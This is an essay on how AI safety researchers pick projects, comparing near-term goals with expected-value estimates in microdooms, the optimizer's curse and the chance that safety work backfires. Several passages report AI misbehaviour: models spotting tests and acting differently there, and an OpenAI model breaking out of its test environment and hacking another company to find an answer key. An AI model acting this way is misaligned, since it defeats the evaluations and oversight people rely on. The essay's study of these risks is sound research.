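# Choosing AI safety research: near-term goals versus estimates of total impact

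## The decision and four ways of making it

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Much of it concerns future systems that could do most work better than people can. Researchers want the arrival of such systems to go well for humanity, but they must choose what to work on before they can see whether it does. Some estimate how much each project would change the final outcome. Others work towards a goal they can reach and check fairly soon, ask which safety plans would still work as AI gets more capable, or hold to a standard of honest effort because they think the odds are bad. These methods can lead to different choices of project, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

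### One researcher, three projects

Take an imaginary researcher who has funding for one project and three candidates.

She could build a method for detecting when an AI model can tell a test from real use. Developers decide whether to release a model partly on how it behaves in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than it will with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. Within each company's line of closed models, the newest scored highest. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on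 being in a test that Apollo's results could not count as reliable evidence of good behaviour. It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models mention a test, it has little effect on what they do.

Or she could work on a mathematical theory of agency, an account of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. If it succeeded, people could use it to reason about systems that nobody has built yet. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo describes developing one such theory, "coalitional agency", which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller ones.

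The remaining candidate is a measurement meant to inform regulation, such as how much of an AI company's research its own AI systems now carry out. Casper and Mindermann list such metrics among their priorities because outside authorities need to know when a system that a company uses only internally has crossed a regulatory threshold. Regulators also have to divide limited staff and money among many risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that better measurement lowers the risk of both overreacting and doing nothing.

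The detection method might give results in months. The theory could take a decade and might never produce results. The measurement could be excellent and still go unused because no regulator adopts it.

### Why the final outcome gives no feedback

All three projects aim, indirectly, to prevent a catastrophe. The one that safety researchers discuss most is loss of control, which Casper and Mindermann describe as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. People might cede control bit by bit, or systems might undermine the measures meant to restrain them. Parts of the second possibility have already occurred. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses an OpenAI model that used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, looking for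 an answer key. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds such scenarios only weakly plausible.

Nobody can settle that disagreement by looking at past cases, because there are none. A doctor who chooses treatments badly can notice that patients fail to recover and adjust, but the researcher gets no such feedback. The event she cares about happens at most once, so she can't learn from how often it occurs. If it happens, it will probably be long after she has picked this project and the next few. It will also have thousands of causes, including other researchers' work, company decisions, laws and luck, so even if the outcome is good, she won't be able to tell whether her own project helped.

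The signals she does get can mislead her. The 2026 essay *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that win users, citations and funding but do nothing to reduce the risk. A widely adopted tool that doesn't help is much harder to spot than one with low adoption, because the people around her will congratulate her on it. Governments face a similar problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

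### Four procedures

She could try to put a number on each project's total impact. The standard tool is expected value: take every possible outcome, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. If the only thing she values here is avoiding an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably permanent), the sum reduces to how much the project changes the probability of one. The changes are tiny, so some researchers count in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in that probability. Dane Sherburn's checklist in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* recommends a rough model of this sort where a researcher can make one. Hers might look like this, with invented numbers:

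| Project | Chance the work succeeds | Chance the right people then use it | Fall in probability of catastrophe if they do | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection method | 30% | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 12 |
| Theory of agency | 2% | 50% | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| Measurement for regulators | 50% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the three before it. Based on these numbers, she works on the theory. Researchers and funders have published real estimates of this kind, with more factors but the same basic form.

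In the second procedure, which needs no such number, she writes down a theory of change, the chain of steps by which she expects the project to lead to the final outcome. She then picks a near-term goal on that chain that she can reach and check soon. Funders look for a theory of change too. *Our grantmaking process*, for example, seeks applicants with a concrete picture of how their work could contribute to a safe transition to advanced AI. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a team that studies the internals of AI models, works through an example close to her first project. The team wants people to be able to check whether future models have the goals their developers intended. Its stepping-stone towards that, which it calls a North Star, is to stop models acting differently in tests. Today's proxy task is to take a current model that acts differently in tests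 and try to suppress the behaviour. The theory of agency has no obvious proxy task yet. For curiosity-driven work, the team suggests setting a time limit (its own target is two weeks), then looking for a task that would validate any insight, and changing project if no such task turns up. For the measurement, she might aim to have two outside groups apply it to the same company's records and get the same answer.

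She could also start from the AI systems and ask what they will be able to do when her result is ready. A safety plan can work at one capability level, meaning how much a system can do, and fail at the next. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that once systems are too capable for people to reliably keep in check, a main remaining strategy is to hand nearly all safety work over to AI systems that deserve the trust. It proposes doing this at a capability level only slightly above the minimum needed for the job. The time available also matters. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will exists and how much lead time it provides, meaning time that developers can spend on safety before a competitor catches up. His cases range from about ten years, with strong international cooperation, to a few months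 for a single leading company, and finally to almost no dedicated effort.

On this view, the detection method is most useful just before a handover, when people must decide whether to trust systems that behave well in tests. The theory fits the ten-year case, but it fits the few-month case only if AI systems do most of the mathematics. Regulators need the measurement before companies reach the level it is supposed to flag.

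The last procedure comes from people who think humanity will probably not survive whatever they do. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, proposed that such people aim for "dignity", which he measures in log odds. The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit, so going from a 1% chance of survival to about 2% is worth one bit, as is going from 50% to about 67%. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* restates the proposal as replacing the goal that humanity survives this century with the goal that one's own actions raise the log odds that it does. People can make progress on the second goal even when the first looks unachievable.

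The new unit by itself would hardly change her choice, because log odds and microdooms rank projects the same way for small changes from the same starting probability. But this approach does change how she is supposed to behave. A contribution counts as dignified only if she makes it without fooling herself about the odds, so she may not defend the theory of agency by saying that everyone is doomed unless it works and she may as well assume it will. She writes down the 2%, tells her funder the same figure, and picks work she could justify even if it fails.

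Few people use only one of these procedures. For example, Sherburn's checklist starts with a believable story of how the project reduces risk and then adds, "better yet", an estimate in microdooms.

### What "works well" can mean

People who argue over these procedures often have different standards in mind. One is accurate prediction, usually tested by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the researcher gives a 30% chance of success to each of twenty projects, about six should succeed. Forecasts about the near future can be scored this way. Zvi mentions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the scheme of plans above, was the second most accurate of 413 entrants forecasting AI developments in 2025. With enough projects and years, somebody could also score the first two columns of the researcher's table,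 but nobody can score the fourth.

A procedure can also work well by helping her choose better projects than she would have without it, and its estimates don't have to be accurate to do this. If every figure in her last column were a hundred times too high, the order would be the same and she would still pick the right project of the three. The figures would badly mislead her, though, if she were deciding whether to leave the field. Conversely, if she gave every project the field's average success rate, her estimates might be well calibrated but wouldn't help her choose between projects.

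A procedure can also affect whether the person using it reports a result that went against her, drops a project that has plainly failed, and is still doing research in five years. It could help a great deal with these things without improving her forecasts. This may matter most when the options are close. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a longtime AI safety strategist, advising people with several competitive career options to go by personal fit and by the energy they feel for the work. If her three projects really are within a factor of two of each other, starting on any of them is probably a better use of her time than spending four months refining the table.

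### Noise and self-deception

Her table can be wrong in two ways. The first is noise, which is random error that is as likely to push an estimate up as down. If she had filled in the theory's row on another day, she might have written 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500. The theory would then have dropped from 20 microdooms to 10, and from first place to a tie for last, even though neither the world nor what she wanted had changed.

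Self-deception is error in the direction one wants. Suppose she studied mathematics and would love the theory to be the right answer. For each uncertain factor, she picks a figure 50% higher than the one she would defend to a sceptic. No single increase looks outrageous, but she multiplies three such factors, so the total is about 3.4 times too high. Without wishful thinking, the estimate would have been about 6 microdooms, which puts the theory last.

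A simple way to write this, if the errors add, is

estimate = true value + lean + noise

where the lean is the part of the error that points the same way every time. Averaging several independent estimates shrinks the noise, and four of them cut its typical size in half. It leaves the lean exactly where it was. Asking colleagues helps only if they don't share her wishes, and most people who work on AI safety would like AI safety work to matter. Karnofsky, in the same essay, expects people always to be prone to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. Google DeepMind's team reports that it is easy to fool oneself when doing research.

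A bias can have innocent causes, such as a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares, and a single estimate can't show which kind of error it contains. A long run of predictions can, if the misses keep falling on the side the forecaster hoped for. She needs more estimates to reduce noise, but to guard against self-deception she needs to write down in advance what would count as failure, or let someone with no stake in the answer judge.

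### The missing comparison

No published study has directly compared the four procedures on AI safety research, and the closest work addresses other questions. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research areas in AI reliability and security by multiplying experts' ratings of importance and tractability, with definitions meant to capture the reduction in severe harm from 10 million dollars of funding. This is close to the first procedure, but the survey does not compare it with another or check later whether the top-ranked areas proved valuable. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asks AI safety and ethics researchers which research methods they find useful, which concerns how to carry out a project more than which one to choose.

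A direct test would assign researchers to procedures at random and have independent judges rate the resulting work years later. Even those judges would be rating papers and tools, because the final outcome would still be unknown. Anyone comparing the procedures therefore has to combine evidence from experiments on goals and predictions in other settings, records of how well experts judge research, and the histories of particular safety programmes. Most of these sources bear on only one of the three standards. For instance, a good forecasting record is evidence that someone predicts accurately, but little evidence of whether they would abandon a project they love.

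## Arguments about explicit estimates: how large the error is

The imaginary researcher's figures were invented, but several people have published real estimates built the same way. Most of these estimates value a whole career in AI safety instead of a single project. Working through them shows how much the answer depends on choices a reader could easily miss.

### What published estimates assume

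Three simple models from 2023 estimate how many microdooms one person averts by working on AI safety. All three assume the field has 350 people. The simplest assumes that growing the field to 10,000 people would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that every newcomer would contribute equally. Dividing 0.10 by 9,650 newcomers gives about 10 microdooms each.

Another assumes diminishing returns. A field of 100,000 people, its ideal size, would cut the probability by 20 percentage points, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. A formula that fits this description, and gives no benefit for no people, is

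R(N) = 0.20 × ln(1 + N) / ln(1 + 100,000)

where N is the size of the field, R(N) is the fall in probability and ln is the natural logarithm. The 351st person then adds

R(351) − R(350) = 0.20 × ln(352/351) / 11.513 = 0.20 × 0.002845 / 11.513 ≈ 0.000049

or 49 microdooms. This figure is almost inversely proportional to the size of the field. For a field of 1,100 people, closer to recent counts, the same formula gives 16.

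The remaining model assumes that the 350 people already avert 10 percentage points between them, and that 10% of them account for 90% of the effect. The mean is 0.10 divided by 350, or 286 microdooms per person. The median person averts 31 and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, so at least 90% of the people avert less than the mean.

The figures 49 and 286 differ because the first is the effect of adding a person to the field and the second is the average effect of the people already there. Somebody deciding whether to join needs the first. The two models give similar estimates of how useful safety work is overall. If N is 350, the logarithmic formula has the field averting 10.2 percentage points of risk, almost exactly what the 286 model assumes. All three models put the average career well above one microdoom, but that agreement is weak evidence because each model assumes that the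 field averts, or could avert, 10 to 20 percentage points of risk.

An estimate from April 2026 counts years of human life instead. It has a deliberately low case and a best guess, and they differ like this:

| Input | Low case | Best guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
| Chance that the field's research works | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Fall in risk if it works | 1% | 5% | 5 |
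| Researchers sharing the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Years they spend on it | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Life-years saved per researcher-year | about 40 | 1 million | about 24,000 |

The low case and the best guess differ by more than a factor of six in only one input, but their results differ by a factor of about 24,000. A researcher takes a year to save the equivalent of one life in the low case and about five minutes in the best guess. The estimate was also meant to include a high case, in which everybody lives until the heat death of the universe, but the number was too large for the calculator.

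Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) while choosing between safety research and getting rich in order to donate. He wanted a lower bound on the value of safety work, so he built a calculator with inputs that he meant to be sceptical. He expressed the result as an equivalent donation to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply.

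Hazem's main inputs are a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and a 5% relative cut in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles. He assumes that a new graduate adds 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000, with a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. He puts about 90 billion people at stake, counting future generations at a discount. On these inputs, the graduate's work is worth 3,400 lives, equivalent to donating $13.6 million at $4,000 per life. Hazem reckons that donations are worth only 74% of their face value if advanced AI may soon transform or end the world anyway, which raises the equivalent donation to $18.4 million, or $5.1 million for each of 3.6 working years.

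Dividing 3,400 lives by 90 billion gives about 0.04 microdooms. That is less than a thousandth of the 49 above, though it covers only a few years of work.

The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but in May a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was actually 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and thinks he probably never checked the number. The result is proportional to this input, so changing only this number to 25% would raise the result to about $170 million a year.

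The estimate still works as a floor with respect to that input. Hazem only needed a figure that the true value was likely to exceed, and his error happened to make the figure too low. If he had instead written 25% for a forecast that was really 0.75%, his floor would have been 33 times too high, and the calculator would not have flagged the mistake.

A weaker part of the floor is the 5% per doubling, which Hazem says nobody has measured and he had to make up. If today's research turns out to be useless for future systems, the true value is close to zero. It could also be negative if safety work does harm, which the calculation assumes never happens. Hazem now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

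### How errors multiply and why the winner disappoints

Suppose an estimate is the product of six factors, each uncertain threefold at one standard deviation. That means that about two times in three, the true value of a factor lies between a third of the guess and three times the guess. If the errors are independent, the product is not uncertain by three to the sixth power, which would be 729-fold, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add:

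√6 × ln 3 = 2.69, and e to the power 2.69 is about 15

So the product is uncertain by a factor of about 15 in each direction. For an estimate of 20 microdooms, the range would be 1.4 to 300, and the true value would fall outside that range one time in three.

Errors like this are equally likely to raise or lower any single estimate, but an estimate picked for being the highest is more likely to be too high. A project can rank first because it is good or because its error was favourable, and usually both have helped. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, a person chooses among three options that are all worth zero, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the highest estimate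 would average about 2.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. A reader noticed that the published figures looked wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) traced them to a faulty simulation and issued a correction. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, compared with the 0.22 originally published, and the person still picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the person picks the best option 98% of the time.

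A project can be a good choice even if its estimate is too high. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on the same problem independently, makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he describes the curse as being too optimistic about what one has chosen. If all the errors are about the same size, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate works poorly when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among thirty charities. For fifteen of them, the typical error in the estimates was half as large as the real differences between charities. For the other fifteen, the speculative ones, it was twice as large as those differences. The two groups were equally good on average. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative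 charity 93% of the time, and a donor who ignored the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives.

This weakens the case for the theory of agency, which ranked first in the researcher's table with 20 microdooms. Her guesses about it are the least grounded of the three, so they could overstate its value the most. A supporter of ambitious theory could reply that the simulation uses the same spread of true values for both groups, and that what matters is the size of the errors relative to that spread. If theories of agency range from worthless to field-changing, while detection methods are all moderately useful, then a high estimate for a theory is more trustworthy than the simulation suggests, but nobody has measured the spread for either.

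A later post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), applies the same reasoning to threats to humanity. Its model draws a hundred threats from a distribution in which most have tiny probabilities, gives each estimate an error of about a hundredfold at one standard deviation, and selects the threat with the highest estimate. That estimate is typically about 60,000 times too high. With ten threats the factor is about 1,000, and cutting the typical error to tenfold reduces the overestimate about a hundredfold.

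These factors don't apply directly to AI, because the model treats each threat as a random draw about which nothing else is known, while people who worry about AI point to specific evidence, such as the AI system that broke out of its test environment. titotal also says the argument is most likely to fail in its assumed distribution of true risks, which nobody can observe. An inflated probability of catastrophe is an error shared by every row of the researcher's table, so it matters for deciding whether to work on AI at all, but much less for choosing among AI safety projects.

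### Adjusting an estimate for its own uncertainty

The standard remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Ranking by the average alone favours the new one, but most people would trust the older one more, because three reviews are little evidence and most restaurants aren't perfect.

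If both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the adjustment is

adjusted estimate = reliability × estimate + (1 − reliability) × prior average

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Reliability is the share of the variation among estimates that reflects real differences. In titotal's simulation, it is 0.8 for well-evidenced charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. If the prior average is zero, an estimate of 250 lives saved shrinks to 200 for a well-evidenced charity and 50 for a speculative one.

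Karnofsky also applies the same formula to claims whose error grows with their size. If the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action has value X with an error of about X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Past a certain point, a bigger claim should change a person's view less. This is why Karnofsky distrusts multiplying a speculative estimate by 10% or 1% to be safe. A fixed discount ignores how weak the estimate is, and a large enough claim will always remain large after the discount.

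That result depends on the bell curve, which makes enormous true values practically impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that the right distribution for such extreme cases is neither normal nor log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If huge values are rare but do occur, the adjustment should be smaller. Ord also thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximising expected value, which few people in the debate rejected, with the use of raw estimates to pursue it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs Anthropic, answered that the distinction matters in practice, and that expected value can be the right goal even if writing down probabilities and payoffs is a poor way to reach it.

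The size of the error also depends heavily on the prior. Another commenter, David Barry, took a figure of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described the best 5% of charities treating a certain disease. A typical charity treating that disease would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they span only a factor of ten. Karnofsky concedes that he can't usefully state his own prior for charities and relies on intuition, which he admits can become an excuse for believing what one wants.

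### How much of a hundredfold lead is real

In a hypothetical example, the researcher estimates that one project is a hundred times as valuable as another. Each estimate is a product of six factors with independent threefold errors, as above. The natural logs of projects' true values have a standard deviation of 1, so a project one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as valuable as the median project.

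The variance of the true values is 1, and the variance of the errors is 6 × (ln 3)², or 7.24. Reliability is therefore 1/(1 + 7.24), about 0.12. To adjust the lead, she multiplies its logarithm by the reliability, which means raising 100 to the power 0.12. Her best guess is then that the true lead is about 1.75-fold, not the hundredfold lead she first estimated.

Discarding so much is less absurd than it sounds, because under these assumptions estimates often differ by this much. If she picked two projects at random, their estimates would differ by a hundredfold or more about a quarter of the time, while their true values would do so in only about one pair in 900.

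Her comparison is more reliable if the two projects share some of their factors. Both estimates might include the probability of catastrophe, the time left before advanced AI arrives, the number of people at stake, and how much of the risk any technical work could remove. An error in one of these changes both estimates by the same multiple, so it cancels when she compares them. With four shared factors, only two sources of error remain, so the error variance drops to 2.41 and reliability rises to 0.29.

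| | No factors shared | Four of six shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Best guess at the true lead, from an apparent hundredfold | 1.75-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Chance that the apparent leader really is better | 66% | 87% |
| Apparent lead needed to expect a true threefold lead | about 8,600-fold | about 43-fold |

Estimates are more trustworthy for comparing two similar projects than for comparing AI safety with malaria, but they are still weak. In her original table, the theory scored 20 microdooms and the detection method 12. Even with four shared factors, that lead shrinks to about 16%, which is no reason to prefer a ten-year project to one that might give results in months. Hazem's hunch was to act on a comparison only when the gap is at least fivefold. In this example, an apparent fivefold gap corresponds to a true gap of 1.2-fold or 1.6-fold.

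These results depend on how precisely she estimates each factor, which she can improve, and on how much projects truly differ, which she can't change. If she could estimate each of the six factors to within 1.5-fold instead of threefold, reliability would rise to 0.50 and the hundredfold lead would shrink only to tenfold, even with nothing shared. If the errors stay threefold but a good project is ten times as valuable as a middling one, rather than 2.7 times, reliability is 0.42 and the lead is about sevenfold. People who think a few projects matter enormously should therefore trust estimates more than people who think most projects are roughly equal, although that belief is hard to check.

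### One chain of reasoning or several

The formula is hard to use directly because almost nobody knows their own error variance. Karnofsky's later proposal doesn't require that number. It appears in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which distinguishes two ways of making decisions. Sequence thinking means building one model, making a best guess at each step and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several angles, drawing a conclusion from each, and limiting the weight of any angle that is very uncertain, however large the number it produces.

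He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker halves her estimate for the vaccine charity twice. She cuts her estimate for the space charity by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and 95% again because charities like it have a worse record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but the space charity can still come out ahead if the imagined future is big enough. The cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but also counts expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation, which all favour vaccines, and chooses the vaccine charity.

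Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking gives better decisions between fixed options. One missing or badly guessed step can completely invalidate a long chain of reasoning, and he argues that successful forecasting systems combine several models so that none dominates. He thinks expert opinion and ordinary moral rules are often better guides to unanticipated effects than a calculation that leaves those effects out.

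Capping the weight of uncertain arguments can also lead people to neglect important ideas, and AI safety is a good example. A decade or two ago, the case for working on AI risk was a speculative chain of reasoning that most experts ignored, the sort of argument to which a cluster thinker gives little weight. Karnofsky lists concerns about global catastrophic risks among the ideas he first resisted and later came to see as extremely important. He recommends sequence thinking for generating and examining ideas, and even believes the world needs more of it. The imaginary researcher would therefore use her table to find out why the theory might matter, then treat the table as one of several considerations when she chooses.

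### Errors in the pessimistic direction

The errors described so far mostly make the chosen project look better than it is, but breaking an outcome into steps can also make it look far too unlikely. The main example in Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and assigned 50% to each. By the time Trump had passed four, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at about 74%.

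Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in arguments of this type. People forget that each probability should assume success at every earlier stage. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, and his chances at the fifth should reflect that. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later write-up of the idea, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention. They also tend to avoid assigning probabilities near 100%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

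All three can affect the researcher's table. Suppose she splits "the theory succeeds" into six steps. At 50% each, she gets 1.6%, and at 80% each, 26%. Both sets of guesses seem modest, but they change the theory's estimated value 16-fold. She should also ask how likely people are to use the detection method *given* that it works, since a method that clearly works will attract users. If she dislikes a project, she can make its estimate very low by listing more things that have to go right, even if each probability looks fair.

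This error and the optimizer's curse have different causes, and one may be large where the other is small, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. Multiplying a chain of probabilities is still valid if each is properly conditional on the earlier steps and every step is necessary. Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether, but a commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used it all the time. Experiments can test whether breaking a question into parts improves predictions.

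### What explicit numbers are still good for

Much of this criticism applies equally to judgments made without numbers. As titotal points out, someone who ranks projects by gut feeling and picks the highest is still choosing among noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies. But explicit estimates are easier for other people to check. Because Hazem wrote down 0.75% and named its source, a stranger could find the mistake within six weeks. If he had only felt that AI catastrophe was unlikely, nobody else could have seen where that feeling came from or corrected it.

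Karnofsky found the same at GiveWell, even while arguing against relying on the totals. He thought its cost-effectiveness analysis had probably done more good by prompting staff to examine and debate their views than by identifying better charities. The 2023 microdoom models can serve this purpose too. Newcomers learn little from the totals, but if they write out the logarithmic model, they see that the value of joining depends heavily on how many people are already in the field, which they can look up.

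Bounds are useful because they don't require every input to be accurate. If a person would choose safety research even with each input set worse than the truth is likely to be, they don't need to settle the exact values. This works only if the inputs really are pessimistic and the effect of the research isn't negative. A lower bound on the value of safety research also doesn't show which safety project to choose.

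A single well-supported factor can also separate projects. Suppose the researcher becomes confident that advanced AI will arrive within two years, while the theory needs ten. She might then cut the theory's chance of succeeding in time from 2% to 1 in 10,000. Its value falls from 20 microdooms to 0.1, and the detection method, at 12, is 120 times as valuable. This gap deserves more trust than the hundredfold lead in the worked example, because most of it comes from one fact she has evidence about, and she would have to be wrong about that fact for the theory to be as valuable as the detection method.

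## Arguments about sign: whether a project helps or harms

Every figure in the researcher's table is positive, so multiplying them can only give a benefit. The table has no column for the chance that a project makes a catastrophe more likely. Shrinking the results to allow for noise doesn't fix this. An estimate of 12 microdooms may become 6 or 0.1, but it can't become negative if the prior average is zero.

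Being wrong about whether a project helps or harms is worse than being wrong about the size of its effect. If the detection method is worth 1 microdoom instead of 12, her work is still slightly useful. If it is worth −12, she would have done better to do nothing, and working harder or persuading others to join her adds to the harm.

### How safety work can do harm

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky picks alignment research as an example of work that seems plainly good, then explains how it could backfire. A new technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked. It might also convince them that the problem is closer to solved than it is, so they move on to other things. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that a group of people could use their better control over AI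 to seize power.

Safety work can also speed up AI development. *A simple argument for trying less hard*, an essay from June 2026, notes that people have raised this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. Publicity, funding and training programmes can also speed up development. According to the essay, AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

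Policy work often reduces one risk while increasing another. Fewer AI projects under tighter control make it less likely that somebody builds a system that escapes control, but also make it easier for a few people to take over. Karnofsky thinks that most work related to policy pushes towards either more or less concentration of power, and that technical results influence policy too.

Some worries are about what would count as a good outcome. If AI systems can suffer, methods for controlling them might cause suffering, and a takeover by people might be worse than a takeover by AI. Other worries are mundane. For example, Karnofsky has heard many stories of people who do great safety work but badly annoy someone. Neither source gives a probability for any particular route to harm, and the essay expresses doubt about several it lists.

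The imaginary researcher can think of a way each of her projects could do harm. Developers might trust a model too much because her detection method found nothing wrong. The theory of agency might help people build more capable agents. A company might see from the measurement for regulators how far it has fallen behind, and hurry as a result.

### What a 51% chance of helping is worth

Suppose the theory of agency would avert 20 microdooms if it helps and cause 20 if it harms, and she gives it a 51% chance of helping. Its expected value is

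0.51 × 20 − 0.49 × 20 = 0.4 microdooms

This is 2% of the benefit she first wrote down. When the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the share that remains is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of helping.

| Chance of helping | Share of the benefit left | Theory (20 microdooms) | Detection method (12 microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 20% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 50% | 10 | 6 |
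| 90% | 80% | 16 | 9.6 |

If she is 60% confident that the detection method helps and 51% confident that the theory does, the detection method is worth six times as much, although the theory ranked first in her original table. Small changes in confidence matter a lot near 50%. Going from 51% to 52% doubles the theory's value, so she might gain more by finding and fixing one way it could backfire than by greatly improving the theory. If the theory's potential harm is 21 microdooms instead of 20, its expected value at 51% confidence is slightly negative.

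In the interview, Wiblin asked whether people could be 60% confident that a project was positive and 40% that it was neutral or harmful, or whether the split was more like 51/49. Karnofsky replied, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He expects the figure to approach "50+ε%", or barely above half, as people learn about more considerations.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrases this as a 49% chance that Karnofsky's actions are making things worse, which is more definite than what he said. The 49% in Wiblin's question included projects that make no difference, which Wiblin considers by far the most likely result. If the whole 49% were neutral, 51% of the benefit would remain, not 2%. Karnofsky was also judging actions by their effects over billions of years. He would probably accept 60/40 for someone with a smaller aim, and he thinks even handing out malaria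 nets is very close to 50/50 when judged by its effects on all future generations.

He still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on. But he doubts that it is orders of magnitude more important than other causes, partly because it is so uncertain whether the work helps or harms.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would be higher, because noise falls as the sample grows. For example, suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm. A thousand independent projects have about a 73% chance of helping on balance, and ten thousand have about a 98% chance. Adding projects raises the chance in this way only if they go wrong for different reasons. If human control over AI turned out to be bad, much of the field would be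 harmful for the same reason, and more projects would add to the harm.

### When there is no number to give

A 51% chance still favours going ahead. Some philosophers think that people often can't justify even that much confidence, or any other precise figure.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites James Lenman (2000) and Hilary Greaves (2016) as earlier sources of this worry. A large part of Lenman's case was that our actions affect who will be born, and therefore everything those people and their descendants do. Greaves distinguished two situations. Leaving home a minute late could cause a distant accident, but it could just as easily prevent one, so it seems fair to let the possibilities cancel out. With a new AI regulation, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves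 calls this second situation "complex cluelessness".

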